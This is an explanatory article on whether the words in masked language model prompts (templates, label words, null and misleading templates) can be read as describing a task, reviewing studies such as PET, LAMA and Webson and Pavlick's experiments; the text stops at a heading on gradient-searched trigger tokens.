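# Can the words in masked language model prompts be read? Templates, trigger tokens and label words

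## How a masked language model is prompted, and what reading a prompt means

A masked language model is a neural network that fills in hidden words using the words on both sides of each gap. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is the best-known one, and RoBERTa and ALBERT are close relatives. Engineers mostly use these models to classify text rather than write it, for example to decide whether a review is favourable or a comment is abusive. One way to do this is to prompt the model. A film review goes into a template such as "[review] It was [MASK].", where [MASK] marks the blank, and the classifier checks whether "great" or "terrible" fits the blank better.

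The template is the fixed text and its blank. "Great" and "terrible" are label words, vocabulary items whose probability in the blank counts as evidence for a class. The verbalizer is the mapping from classes to label words, and the template and verbalizer make up the prompt. People often call these systems interpretable, unlike a classifier made of numerical weights, because the whole prompt consists of words. That description is less clear than it sounds, and clarifying it requires some knowledge of what the model learned before it was prompted.

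### Masked-word training

Next-word models such as GPT-2 predict each word only from the words before it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict a word from the text on both sides. But in a network with many layers, information about a word can reach its own prediction through the neighbouring words, which makes the task trivial, so they hid the word.

BERT's training procedure randomly picks 15% of the tokens in each sequence. A token is a word or a piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 30,000. A special mask token replaces the original at 80% of the picked positions, a random token replaces it at 10%, and the original stays in place at the other 10%. The model produces a score for each item in the vocabulary at every picked position, and training adjusts the weights to make the original token more probable. BERT was trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5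 billion words of English Wikipedia. *RoBERTa* (2019) kept this procedure but drew a new masking pattern each time a sequence was used in training.

Devlin and colleagues turned the trained model into a classifier by replacing its word-predicting layer with a new matrix that had one row per class. They multiplied this matrix by the model's output vector at a special token that opens every input, and trained the whole system on labelled examples. The matrix's rows don't correspond to words, so they can't be read. Prompting instead keeps the word-predicting layer and gives the model a gap to fill, like the ones it had in training.

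### From classes to words

Schick and Schütze (2020) gave the method its standard form, pattern-exploiting training (PET), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. "Pattern" is their word for the template. In their example, "This was the best pizza I've ever had" has one label and "You can get better sushi for half the price" has another. These two sentences alone don't show which label "Pizza was average. Not worth the price" should get, but the answer is clear once the reader knows that the task is to spot remarks about prices. In their view, a template supplies that description of the task.

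Write P(x) for the input x inside the template, v(l) for the label word of class l, and M(w | z) for the raw score that the model gives to word w in the blank of text z. The score of a class is the score of its label word, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s(l \mid x) = M(v(l) \mid P(x)), \qquad q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(l \mid x)}}{\sum_{l'} e^{s(l' \mid x)}}$$

The sum runs over the classes, not the vocabulary. For example, if "great" scores 6 in the blank for some review and "terrible" scores 4, the probability of the positive class is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴) ≈ 403 / (403 + 55), or about 0.88.

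The result depends only on the gap between the two scores, so 106 and 104 would give the same result as 6 and 4. The classifier ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If "long" scores 9, it is by far the model's highest-scoring filler, but the classifier still returns 0.88 for positive. That figure also doesn't show how much the review contributed. If the same template around an empty review also yields 6 and 4, the higher score for "great" comes from the template and the review has added nothing. Someone who sees only the output "great" can't tell whether another word scored higher or whether the review affected the result.

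The formal definition also doesn't require a label word's meaning to match its class. Schick and Schütze require only that the verbalizer give each class its own word, so "table" and "seven" would be valid label words. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) later restates the definition, describing the verbalizer as mapping each label to a token "representing its meaning in the pattern", which assumes that the label word works through its meaning.

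PET then trains the model on a few labelled examples, using the cross-entropy between q and the true label as the loss. On Yelp restaurant reviews, where the task is to predict one to five stars, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier trained on ten labelled examples reached 21.1% accuracy, about chance. PET reached 52.9% with the same examples, though it also had a large pool of unlabelled reviews. Further pretraining the ordinary classifier on Yelp text did not close the gap, so the extra text does not fully explain PET's advantage. Something in the prompt also helps, but these results don't show whether it helps by describing the task.

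Schick and Schütze had no reliable way to tell which PET templates would work, so they trained a separate model for each prompt instead of choosing among them. They then used all of these models to label the unlabelled text and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. That final classifier has a numerical output matrix and no prompt, so PET's prompts can be read only as part of the intermediate models.

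### Frozen and tuned models

The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) sorts prompting methods by which parameters training changes. In a frozen model, the pretrained weights stay fixed while the prompt is in use. AutoPrompt, which searches automatically for template words, uses a frozen model. PET uses a tuned model, meaning that it updates the weights on prompted examples.

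Whether the model is frozen or tuned affects how a reader can interpret the words in its prompt. Suppose someone swaps the label words, so that "terrible" stands for positive reviews. In a frozen model, the swap turns most right answers into wrong ones, because the model learned in pretraining to prefer "great" after a glowing review, and that preference doesn't change. In a tuned model, the loss rewards a high score for whichever word the verbalizer assigns, so with enough labelled examples the model can learn to put "terrible" after praise. A reader who relies on the dictionary meaning would then think "terrible" marks a negative review when it marks a positive one.

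A model tuned on only a few examples has less opportunity to drift. Schick and Schütze also tried to limit the drift by adding a small amount of ordinary masked-word prediction to the loss, so that the model would not lose its language ability while learning the task. This helped a lot with ten training examples and less as the number grew. A model tuned on ten examples probably still uses "great" much as it did before, but it would be rash to assume the same of one tuned on a hundred thousand.

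### Three tasks

Most of the evidence on prompt words comes from three tasks. One is sentiment classification, which means deciding how favourable a text is. The SST-2 dataset labels extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. The Yelp dataset labels reviews with one to five stars, for which Schick and Schütze used the label words "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great".

Natural language inference (NLI) means deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Some datasets have two classes, "follows" and "does not follow", and others split the second into contradiction and lack of connection. A typical template puts the blank between the sentences: "Mia likes pie? [MASK], Mia hates pie." The usual label words are "yes" for a hypothesis that follows and "no" for one that does not, with "maybe" added if there is a third class.

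Fact retrieval needs no verbalizer, because the word in the blank is itself the answer. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built the standard benchmark, LAMA. Its largest part takes about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, an online database, covering 41 relations such as "capital of". The researchers wrote one template per relation by hand and kept only single-token answers. They left every model frozen and counted how often the right answer ranked first among about 21,000 candidates. BERT-large ranked it first for 32.3% of facts on average, while a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer for a relation scored 22.0%. BERT-large's accuracy was 74.5% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations.

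Petroni and colleagues also noticed that for some relations another wording did better or worse than the one they had chosen. They reasonably concluded that LAMA scores are a lower bound on a model's knowledge. But the observation is also a problem for anyone who wants to read templates, because wordings that a reader would take as equivalent produced different results.

### Where masked models are still prompted

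Most prompting today involves large next-word models, but masked models take little compute to run and are still widely used for classification. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, took ModernBERT, a masked model with a newer architecture and more varied training text, and tuned it on 20 million examples from a collection of tasks written as instructions. In most of these examples, the answer was a single masked token. The tuned model, with 395 million parameters, scored 43.1% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. Llama 3.2 1B, a next-word model more than twice its size, scored 45.8%. The older RoBERTa-large, tuned the same way, scored 33.1%, compared with 25% for guessing.

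Their template presents the options as a lettered list and uses the letters, which the researchers call semantically empty, as label words. One reason they give for looking beyond meaningful label words is that performance in earlier work varied a lot between words with similar meanings. The template also has a vocabulary item immediately before the blank that was deliberately left unused in pretraining. This item had no meaning until tuning made it a signal that the answer comes next.

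Recent papers still use prompts in the older style. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) uses the template "Ye hai [MASK]!" ("This is [MASK]!") on Urdu in Latin letters, with label words such as "muhabbat" (love) and "acha" (good) for harmless comments and "nafrat" (hatred) and "bura" (bad) for toxic ones. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), on the same problem, combines multilingual BERT with templates that mix fixed text and trained vectors. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) gives each category of implicit hate speech a set of label words, expands the set automatically, and then filters it by similarity to the category's name.

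Masked-word training has also returned in masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masks much as BERT does, except that the share of masked tokens varies at random during training. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that this difference is enough to make the model a text generator. The model starts from a sequence of masks, fills them in, keeps a few of the predictions, and repeats. In *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) trained such models with masks in the prompt as well as in the response. The models could then fill in missing parts of their own prompt templates from a few examples, and those templates matched or beat hand-written ones. When models write their own prompts, it becomes more important to know what people can learn by reading them.

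### What "interpretable" can mean

Many papers claim, usually in passing, that discrete prompts (those made of vocabulary items) are interpretable. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) calls them "human-readable and thus easily interpretable". Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning after Prompting*, go further and call their prompt and verbalizers "fully understandable to humans". *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) refers to "real natural language tokens, which are human-readable".

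Often the claim is that discrete prompts are easier to interpret than continuous ones, which are sequences of trained vectors that need not match any word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) is typical in making this comparison. It could be true even if discrete prompts are also hard to interpret, and the same literature often warns that they can be. *Prompt Waywardness* notes, directly after the sentence just quoted, that AutoPrompt's results are not readable. *RLPrompt* (2022) says that discrete prompts can be easier to interpret, but reports that its own optimised ones "tend to be gibberish". *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes most of its prompts as "readable but in-comprehensible", which implies that a prompt can be read without being understood.

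*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) sets a more demanding standard. An ideally interpretable prompt would clearly describe the task in natural language, ask for a result, and make it easy to see why the model responds as it does. A prompt can meet the first two conditions without the third, so it helps to split "interpretable" into separate properties.

**Plausibility** means that a person can see a connection between the prompt's words and the task. For example, "In summary, the restaurant is [MASK]" is a plausible template for restaurant reviews. A person can judge this without running a model, so plausibility alone is no evidence about what any model does.

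**Sensitivity to meaning** means that changing what the words mean changes the model's behaviour in the way a reader would expect. Testing for it requires a model and at least two prompts. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) runs such a test on fact retrieval. It inserts a negation into each LAMA template, which changes what a reader would put in the blank. It also puts a stray word before statements, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK].", which should not change a reader's answer. A model can fail by giving the same answer despite the negation or by changing its answer because of the stray word.

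**Predictive reading** means that a person can tell from a prompt's words alone, before testing it, how it will perform. This is the most useful of the three to an engineer, who could then choose a prompt by looking at it.

A prompt can easily have one of these properties and lack another. Schick and Schütze wrote four templates for Yelp:

- It was [MASK]. [review]
- Just [MASK]! [review]
- [review] All in all, it was [MASK].
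- [review] In summary, the restaurant is [MASK].

All four are plausible and use the same five label words. After tuning on ten examples, the worst gave 39.6% accuracy and the best 52.4%. Few readers would be confident about which was which. The problem was no smaller with frozen models. On a task of sorting questions into ten topics, the average prompt scored 44.0% and the best one 56.4%, and Schick and Schütze stress that they could not have picked the best without the test set. Results can be hard to predict even for LAMA prompts that look easier. Given "Hamburg Airport is named after [MASK]", BERT-large ranked "Hess", "Hermann" and "Schmidt" above "Hamburg".

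A model can also be insensitive to the meaning of a plausible prompt. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, found that models learned NLI as fast from templates containing an irrelevant sentence about fish stock as from sensible instructions. Sensitivity to meaning would not guarantee predictive reading either. For example, a frozen model might switch from "great" to "terrible" whenever someone changes "It was" to "It was not". Its use of the template would track the meaning, but a reader still could not tell whether its accuracy will be 70% or 90%.

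An expert could also, at least in principle, predict how well a prompt will do without finding it plausible. If experience showed that templates ending in a colon do better, the expert could rank unfamiliar prompts correctly while seeing no connection between their words and the task.

Papers do not always distinguish these properties. Wang and colleagues adopt a definition of explainability close to predictive reading, the degree to which a person can reliably anticipate the model's predictions. But they evaluate their automatically extracted label words by counting how many of the top 50 for each class appear on a hand-made list of sentiment words. This count measures plausibility, since a high score would show that the words look right to a person, but not that the person could anticipate any of the model's predictions.

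## Whether the meaning of a hand-written template matters

Much of the work on prompting assumes that a template helps a model by describing the task, just as an explanation usually helps a person learn a task faster. Webson and Pavlick imagine a person who reads two sentences, one reporting that searchers in Iraq have not yet found any weapons of mass destruction and the other reporting that they have, and who must answer 0 or 1 for a reward. The person would need many tries to work out what earns the reward, but could answer straight away if the experimenter asked whether the first sentence makes the second definitely correct.

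If the meaning of a template matters, a prompted model should need fewer examples than an ordinary classifier, and a template that describes the wrong task should remove that advantage. There is good evidence that prompted models need fewer examples, but it is much less clear that this depends on the template having the right meaning.

### How many examples a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, compared two ways of tuning RoBERTa-large. One used a hand-written prompt, and the other used a new output layer with one row per class. They trained both on 10 examples, then on 15, 20 and so on up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size. The result is two curves of accuracy against number of examples, and the prompt's advantage is the average horizontal gap between them. Let n_H(a) be the number of examples that the ordinary classifier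 needs to reach accuracy a, and n_P(a) the number that the prompted model needs. Over the range of accuracies from a₀ to a₁ that both reach,

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{a_1 - a_0} \int_{a_0}^{a_1} \big( n_H(a) - n_P(a) \big)\, da$$

On MNLI, a large NLI dataset, the prompted model needed about 3,500 fewer examples than the ordinary classifier. It needed about 280 fewer on RTE, a small NLI dataset, and about 750 fewer on BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage. The one exception was WiC, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and where the prompted model needed about 420 more examples. The comparison somewhat favours prompts because it uses the best template for each task.

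These figures don't isolate the template's effect, because a prompted model also has label words and keeps the word-predicting layer from pretraining. Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, removed all the template's words and picked the label words at random. The tuned models still beat ordinary classifiers significantly on three tasks with RoBERTa and on five with ALBERT. So part of the benefit comes from having the model fill in a blank, whatever words the prompt contains.

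Le Scao and Rush also compared the templates for each task. In nearly every experiment, results varied more between repeated runs of one template than between templates. They had expected that, if a template describes the task, different valid descriptions would help by different amounts. But several correct descriptions could just as plausibly help equally, so a better test would include templates that describe the task wrongly.

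### Templates with the wrong meaning

To test whether a template's meaning matters, Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 NLI templates of five kinds. They finished all the templates before evaluating any, so they could not adjust the wording to suit the results. They used "yes" and "no" as the label words throughout. Their main dataset was RTE, where a hypothesis either follows from the premise or does not, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. They chose ALBERT as their masked model because it did better than BERT and RoBERTa in preliminary trials.

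They tuned ALBERT on between 4 and 256 examples, using four random seeds. For a given seed, every template used the same training examples. The table shows one template of each kind, without its final blank, and ALBERT's median accuracy, in percent, for all templates of that kind.

| Kind of template | Example | 4 examples | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructive | [premise] Are we justified in saying that "[hypothesis]"? | 58.3 | 67.0 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
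| Moderately misleading | [premise] Can that be paraphrased as: "[hypothesis]"? | 56.5 | 60.8 | 65.2 | 77.4 |
| Extremely misleading | [premise] Is this French? [hypothesis] | 58.8 | 63.9 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| Irrelevant | [premise] Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "[hypothesis]"? | 63.0 | 67.9 | 72.9 | 76.7 |
| Null | [premise] [hypothesis] | 55.6 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 73.3 |

The absolute figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same validation set to choose each run's best checkpoint and to report its accuracy. This should affect all five kinds about equally.

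A moderately misleading template describes a task that resembles NLI but has different answers, such as deciding whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise. One of the researchers checked 30 training examples by hand and found that 17 of the hypotheses followed from their premises, but only one was a paraphrase. A model that interpreted the paraphrase template literally would answer "no" to almost everything and be right about half the time on NLI. An extremely misleading template describes an unrelated task, such as "Is this French?", for which the correct answer is always "no".

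ALBERT learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. The irrelevant templates had a higher median up to 32 examples and a slightly lower one after that, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Results with extremely misleading templates did not differ significantly from those with instructive ones either. ALBERT did worse with moderately misleading templates than with instructive ones, and the difference was significant from 16 to 64 examples.

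T0, a model trained to follow written instructions, showed the opposite pattern and did worse with the extremely misleading templates. No single account of how the meaning interferes fits both models. For example, a question about paraphrase may be close enough to NLI to interfere with it, while a question about French is not, but that would explain only the earlier result.

Irrelevant templates also did as well as instructive ones on Adversarial NLI, a harder dataset with three classes, though ALBERT needed far more examples. With 1,024 examples, its median accuracy was 55.6% with either instructive or irrelevant templates, 54.1% with moderately misleading ones, 53.3% with extremely misleading ones, and 49.9% with null templates.

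### The other models

Webson and Pavlick gave the same templates to several models that are not masked models in BERT's sense. T5 takes in one text and generates another. T0 is a version of T5 tuned on more than 60 datasets, none of them for NLI, which its makers formatted with hundreds of hand-written prompts. T0++ is a version trained on even more datasets. GPT-3 is a next-word model with 175 billion parameters, which Webson and Pavlick kept frozen, and they put 16 solved examples in its input. In the table below, "yes" means instructive templates were significantly better than the kind named at the top of the column.

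| Model | Examples | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALBERT | 4–256 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T5, 770 million | 4–256 | no | no | no | no |
| T5, 3 billion | 4–256 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T5, 11 billion | 16 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| T0, 3 billion | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| T0, 3 billion | 4–256 | no | yes | no | yes |
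| T0, 11 billion | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| T0, 11 billion | 16 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T0++, 11 billion | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | yes | no | no | yes |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 16 | no | no | no | yes |

The paper's main claim, that models learn as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones, has no exceptions among the models that had training examples. ALBERT and most of the other models did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one misleading kind, but GPT-3 and the smallest T5 did not, although the paper states that every model did. Null templates did badly overall, but the smallest T5 did not do significantly worse with them.

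### What the small differences show

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that there is none, because a real difference can easily go undetected if the runs are few or noisy. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge this, and say their argument depends on how small the differences are, not on the significance tests.

The argument holds for ALBERT. After 128 examples, its mean accuracy was 76.6% with instructive templates and 77.0% with irrelevant ones. The standard deviation was 5.5 points across the 40 instructive runs (ten templates with four seeds each) and 2.0 points across the 20 irrelevant runs (five templates with four seeds each). This gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in means from about 1.5 points in favour of instructive templates to about 2.4 points in favour of irrelevant ones. The interval is rough because runs that share a template are not independent,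 but it makes a large benefit from instructions unlikely. For the 11-billion-parameter T0 and T0++, the medians for the two kinds of template were less than a point apart after 16 examples.

The argument is weaker for T5 and GPT-3. After 128 examples, the 3-billion-parameter T5 had a median of 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones. GPT-3 had medians of 65.3% and 61.0%, from a single run of each template. Gaps of four or five points are not small by the standards of this literature, so it is safer to say that the experiment didn't settle whether instructions helped these two models.

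After 32 examples, ALBERT's results also varied more with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs compared with 2.4. So someone choosing a template could correctly judge that it describes the task and still have a poor idea of how well it would perform.

### Punctuation and null templates

Webson and Pavlick put the hypothesis in quotation marks with a question mark after it in every irrelevant template, to match the punctuation of the instructive templates. Removing these marks from the irrelevant templates substantially reduced accuracy for both ALBERT and T0, but removing them from the instructive templates made no significant difference to either model.

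This qualifies the main result, because a quoted sentence followed by a question mark already looks like something that needs a "yes" or "no", even after a remark about zoning. Without the marks, the irrelevant templates fell behind but the instructive ones did not, so the instructive words apparently supply something that the irrelevant words lack. With the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, however, the marks made no difference to irrelevant templates, and removing them from instructive templates improved accuracy at 32 and 64 examples.

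The order of the parts affects how well a model learns even in null templates, which add no words to the premise and hypothesis. In a masked model the blank can go anywhere, so the researchers tried all six orders of premise, hypothesis and blank on ALBERT. With "[premise] [MASK] [hypothesis]", the model learned nearly as fast as with the average instructive template once it had 32 examples. "[MASK] [hypothesis] [premise]" came second among the six, but swapping the premise and hypothesis in it produced the worst null template.

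ALBERT learned badly from "[hypothesis] [MASK] [premise]", but when the same order included punctuation, it learned as fast as it did from instructive templates. The punctuated versions were Schick and Schütze's NLI templates, which contain quotation marks, a question mark and a vertical bar but no words. Webson and Pavlick note that many later papers adopted these templates. Because the templates contain no instruction, a model's success with them is not evidence that it understood one.

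### Lack of skill and lack of compliance

Equal accuracy with good and bad instructions doesn't necessarily mean that the instructions weren't understood. A person might understand an instruction and still do no better with it, because the task is too hard or because they choose to ignore it. Webson and Pavlick call these a lack of competence and a lack of compliance, and discuss whether either could explain their results.

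They accept that the models' lack of competence is a problem when there are no training examples. Every model they tested without examples, apart from the T0 family, scored barely above chance, so a bad template could hardly lower its accuracy. They therefore rely on results from models trained on a few examples, which reach reasonable accuracy.

That reply is only partly convincing for ALBERT. With four examples, when an explanation of the task ought to be most useful, its medians ranged from 55.6% to 63.0%, still close to guessing. With 128 examples it could clearly do the task, but those examples also show what the task is, so an instruction can add less. The results at 16 and 32 examples are probably the most informative, because ALBERT had learned something by then and results still differed between kinds of template, though not in the order that the templates' meanings would suggest.

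A subtler version of the objection is that models never judge whether one sentence follows from another. They might instead rely on shortcuts, such as counting shared words, which would make a description of the task useless to them. The researchers report that their models transferred reasonably well to HANS, a dataset built to expose such shortcuts. These results, which they describe as preliminary, make it unlikely that the models rely entirely on shortcuts, but the models may still rely on them a good deal.

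As for compliance, their reply is that a model that ignored its template would do equally well with every kind, and most models did not. The reply is sound, but it does not cover every model. For ALBERT, the difference between instructive and moderately misleading templates is good evidence, because most templates of both kinds have the same punctuation. The difference between instructive and null templates is weaker evidence, because null templates lack punctuation as well as words. GPT-3 showed only the second difference and the smallest T5 showed neither, so both models may well have ignored the templates' meaning.

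Compliance with a template is also harder to test in a tuned model than in a frozen one, because tuning rewards the correct NLI label even if the template is a question about whether the text is French. A model that began by answering that question would lose accuracy and learn to stop. High accuracy after tuning shows that the template's meaning didn't prevent learning, but it doesn't show how the model treated the question at the start.

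### Naming the task without writing a sentence

If a template's words don't work as instructions, they could still help by being related to the task. To separate fluency from relevance, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Prompts Solve NLP Tasks Using Natural Language?*, tuned RoBERTa-large on eight datasets with three kinds of template. For film reviews, the fluent template was "[review] It was [MASK]." The second, which they call a schema, was "[review] Sentiment: [MASK]." The third was a null template. All three used the same hand-chosen label words.

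With few training examples, accuracy on SST-2 was 92.6% for the fluent template, 93.2% for the schema and 92.7% for the null template. These are practically the same, since the standard deviations over five runs were up to 0.6 points. On MPQA, a dataset about opinions, accuracy was 84.5% for the fluent template and 85.2% for the schema, but 80.6% for the null template, a drop larger than the variation between runs.

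Schemas had the highest average on seven of the eight datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompts need not follow the way people speak and write, but that words related to the task help when examples are few. Their evidence that grammar is unnecessary is strong, since ungrammatical schemas did at least as well as fluent sentences on every dataset. The evidence for task-related words is less consistent. Schemas beat null templates by 4.6 points on MPQA but by only 0.5 on SST-2, and on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge grammaticality, the null template was ahead by 0.1.

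The fluent templates beat null templates on four datasets and lost to them on four, including SST-5, a five-class version of the film review task, where the null template led by 49.0% to 47.2%. One possible reason is that "It was" is a natural way to open a sentence but doesn't mention sentiment, while "Sentiment:" names the task. Fluent templates and schemas therefore differ in both content and form, and the schemas' small lead may be due more to their content than to their form.

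When the researchers trained on the full datasets, schemas and null templates each did better on four datasets. A gap remained on customer reviews, where the schema scored 91.8% and the null template 87.5%.

Logan and colleagues, who introduced and recommended null templates, had judged them more favourably. They tested RoBERTa-large and ALBERT on eight tasks and called null templates competitive with hand-written ones. When all of RoBERTa's weights were tuned, the null template did better on four tasks and worse on the other four. But it scored 54.6% against 68.8% on RTE and 83.8% against 92.6% on SST-2, and with losses that large, "competitive" seems generous.

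Those losses are weak evidence that a template's meaning matters. The hand-written template for RTE was "[premise]? [MASK], [hypothesis]", with a separator token before the blank. It adds punctuation but no words, so the 14 points can't have come from a description of the task. The losses also disappeared under BitFit, a training method that updates only the model's bias terms, about 0.1% of its parameters. RTE accuracy was then 64.9% with the hand-written template and 65.4% with the null one.

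Two of the tasks, which ask whether a pair of sentences or questions are paraphrases, had a hand-written template that describes the decision the model has to make. It was "[first] and [second] have [MASK] meanings", with "similar" and "different" as label words. When all weights were tuned, null templates scored higher than this one on both tasks with both models. Under BitFit, the hand-written template scored higher in all four cases. Whether the description helped therefore depended on how the model was trained, and no one could have predicted this from the template's wording alone.

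Logan and colleagues also wrote one template per task by intuition, without tuning it. Their NLI template labelled each part explicitly, as "Premise: … Hypothesis: … Label: [MASK]". Overall, these templates did noticeably worse than the ones from earlier papers. Some of the label words also changed, so the templates' wording may not be the only cause, but more explicit wording evidently didn't guarantee an improvement.

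The two studies disagree most directly on SST-2. Both used RoBERTa-large with "great" and "terrible" as label words, and both obtained 92.6% with "It was" in the template. Without "It was", Yang and colleagues obtained 92.7% and Logan and colleagues 83.8%. This nine-point gap is larger than any difference Yang and colleagues found between templates when the label words were chosen by hand. Details of the training set-up probably explain the gap, and they make small differences between templates hard to trust.

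### More words, better results

The best evidence in favour of hand-written templates comes from Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*. They wrote 23 templates for each of three tasks: Yelp reviews, news topics and question topics. For news, the templates fell into four groups like these:

- Null: [headline] [MASK] [text]
- Punctuation only: ([MASK]) [headline] [text]
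- Short phrase: [headline] [text] Category: [MASK].
- Question and answer: [headline] [text] Question: What is the topic of this article? Answer: [MASK].

They tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa on 10 or 100 examples and averaged the results over five training sets. For every task and both training sizes, null templates did worst, followed by punctuation, then short phrases, and questions did best. They repeated the experiment with BERT, ALBERT and larger models, and the order held with very few exceptions. Templates that did well with one model also tended to do well with another.

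This is a rare case of something close to predictive reading, because an engineer who knew the rule could make a reasonable guess about which of two new templates for a topic classifier would do better. Schick and Schütze applied the rule when they entered RAFT, a benchmark of practical classification tasks that has no labelled test data for tuning, and wrote only question-and-answer templates. PET had the best average score of any system there, at 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for people without special expertise. PET's score also depends on unlabelled text and on combining several prompts, so it doesn't measure the contribution of the questions.

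Schick and Schütze acknowledge that their results contradict those of Logan and colleagues on whether null templates are good enough. The difference in tasks may be part of the reason. Schick and Schütze deliberately avoided the standard academic benchmarks that Logan and colleagues used, and chose tasks with four to ten classes. A word like "Category" may do more to narrow down what belongs in the blank when there are ten possible topics than when the only choices are "yes" and "no".

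These results don't contradict Webson and Pavlick, however, because the experiment included no misleading questions. It shows that a relevant question works better than a short phrase, and that a short phrase works better than nothing, but not how "Question: Is this French? Answer: [MASK]." would have performed. Perhaps the words "Question" and "Answer" account for most of the benefit, by signalling that a short answer comes next. Ranking the four groups by length also gives the same order, so an engineer could use the rule successfully without knowing whether meaning matters.

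Schick and Schütze tested nonsense prompts, which had random tokens around the input and random label words. They added these one at a time to three good prompts in PET, which combines the models for all its prompts. Accuracy hardly changed even when more than half the prompts were nonsense. With nonsense prompts alone it was much lower, except for news topics with 100 examples. Because the template and the label words were both random, the test can't separate their effects on accuracy. The results also suggest that an individual prompt in a PET system may contribute very little to the result.

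### Frozen models and recent work

Further training teaches a model to disregard a bad template, but instruction-tuned models can be tested without it. Of the models Webson and Pavlick tested with no examples, only T0++ did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other kind. So the meaning of a template can matter, at least after training on a large and varied set of instructions.

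T0++ also scored 78% on the NLI task with the template "[premise] Is this grammatically correct? [hypothesis]", the same as with a proper instruction. Experts wrote the RTE sentences and all of them are grammatical, so a model that answered the question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ was given no examples from which it could learn to ignore the question, yet it evidently treated a pair of sentences as an NLI problem. After 16 training examples, it no longer did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, which fits the idea that examples override the template.

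In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) kept BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 frozen and put texts into templates written for the task, templates written for a different task, or strings of random words such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" They turned each combined text into a single vector, usually by averaging the model's output vectors, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from it. If a relevant template makes a model pick out the relevant features of a text, the classifier should do better with that template than with the others.

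Adding a template improved the vectors only sometimes. On toxic comments and film reviews, BERT's vectors generally improved with any template, even one made of random words, but relevant templates helped more. RoBERTa's results varied by dataset, and GPT-2's vectors got worse on both tasks. On RTE, most templates reduced accuracy with vectors from BERT's final layer, but relevant ones did not. Overall, the researchers found no consistent link between a template's relevance and the quality of the vectors. Their method avoids the problems of tuning, but it tests something different from prompting because it uses neither a blank nor label words. A template might help a model predict the right word in a blank without improving the average vector for the whole text.

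The instruction-tuned masked models of Clavié and colleagues differed even more at recognising reports of drug side effects than on general knowledge. Without any examples, ModernBERT scored 53.3 and RoBERTa-large 16.2. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to ModernBERT's larger and more varied pretraining data. They did not try misleading instructions. In their general-knowledge test, they instruct the model to read the question carefully and select the right answer. It would be easy and worthwhile to check what happens with an instruction to select a wrong answer.

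Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran this kind of check on Qwen3.5, a family of instruction-tuned next-word models. They gave each model the same input twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with one that altered the task. The altered instruction was to give an incorrect option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite sentiment of a review, or twice the answer to a sum. Among the inputs that the model got right under the ordinary instruction, they counted how often it gave the same answer under the altered one. Counting only these inputs deals with the competence objection, since the model has already shown that it can do the task.

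On a reading comprehension test with an altered instruction, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the ordinary answer 95.7% of the time, while the largest, with 27 billion, did so 4.2% of the time. Sentiment classification showed the same general trend, even though the small models were already good at the task. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, the largest model ignored the altered instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter one. Models of intermediate size were the most sensitive to how the researchers phrased the instruction.

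Instruction-tuned models are still sensitive to other simple changes that leave the task the same for a reader. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that, with an explicit instruction in the prompt, accuracy on multiple-choice questions drops significantly when the options are labelled in a different style, such as Roman numerals instead of letters.

The results for large Qwen models may not apply to masked models. The smallest Qwen model in the experiment mostly carried on with the usual task, even though it has more than three times as many parameters as ALBERT. If size and instruction tuning are what make a model respond to the meaning of its instructions, then BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are unlikely to do so, because they are small and have had no instruction tuning.

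## Trigger tokens found by gradient search

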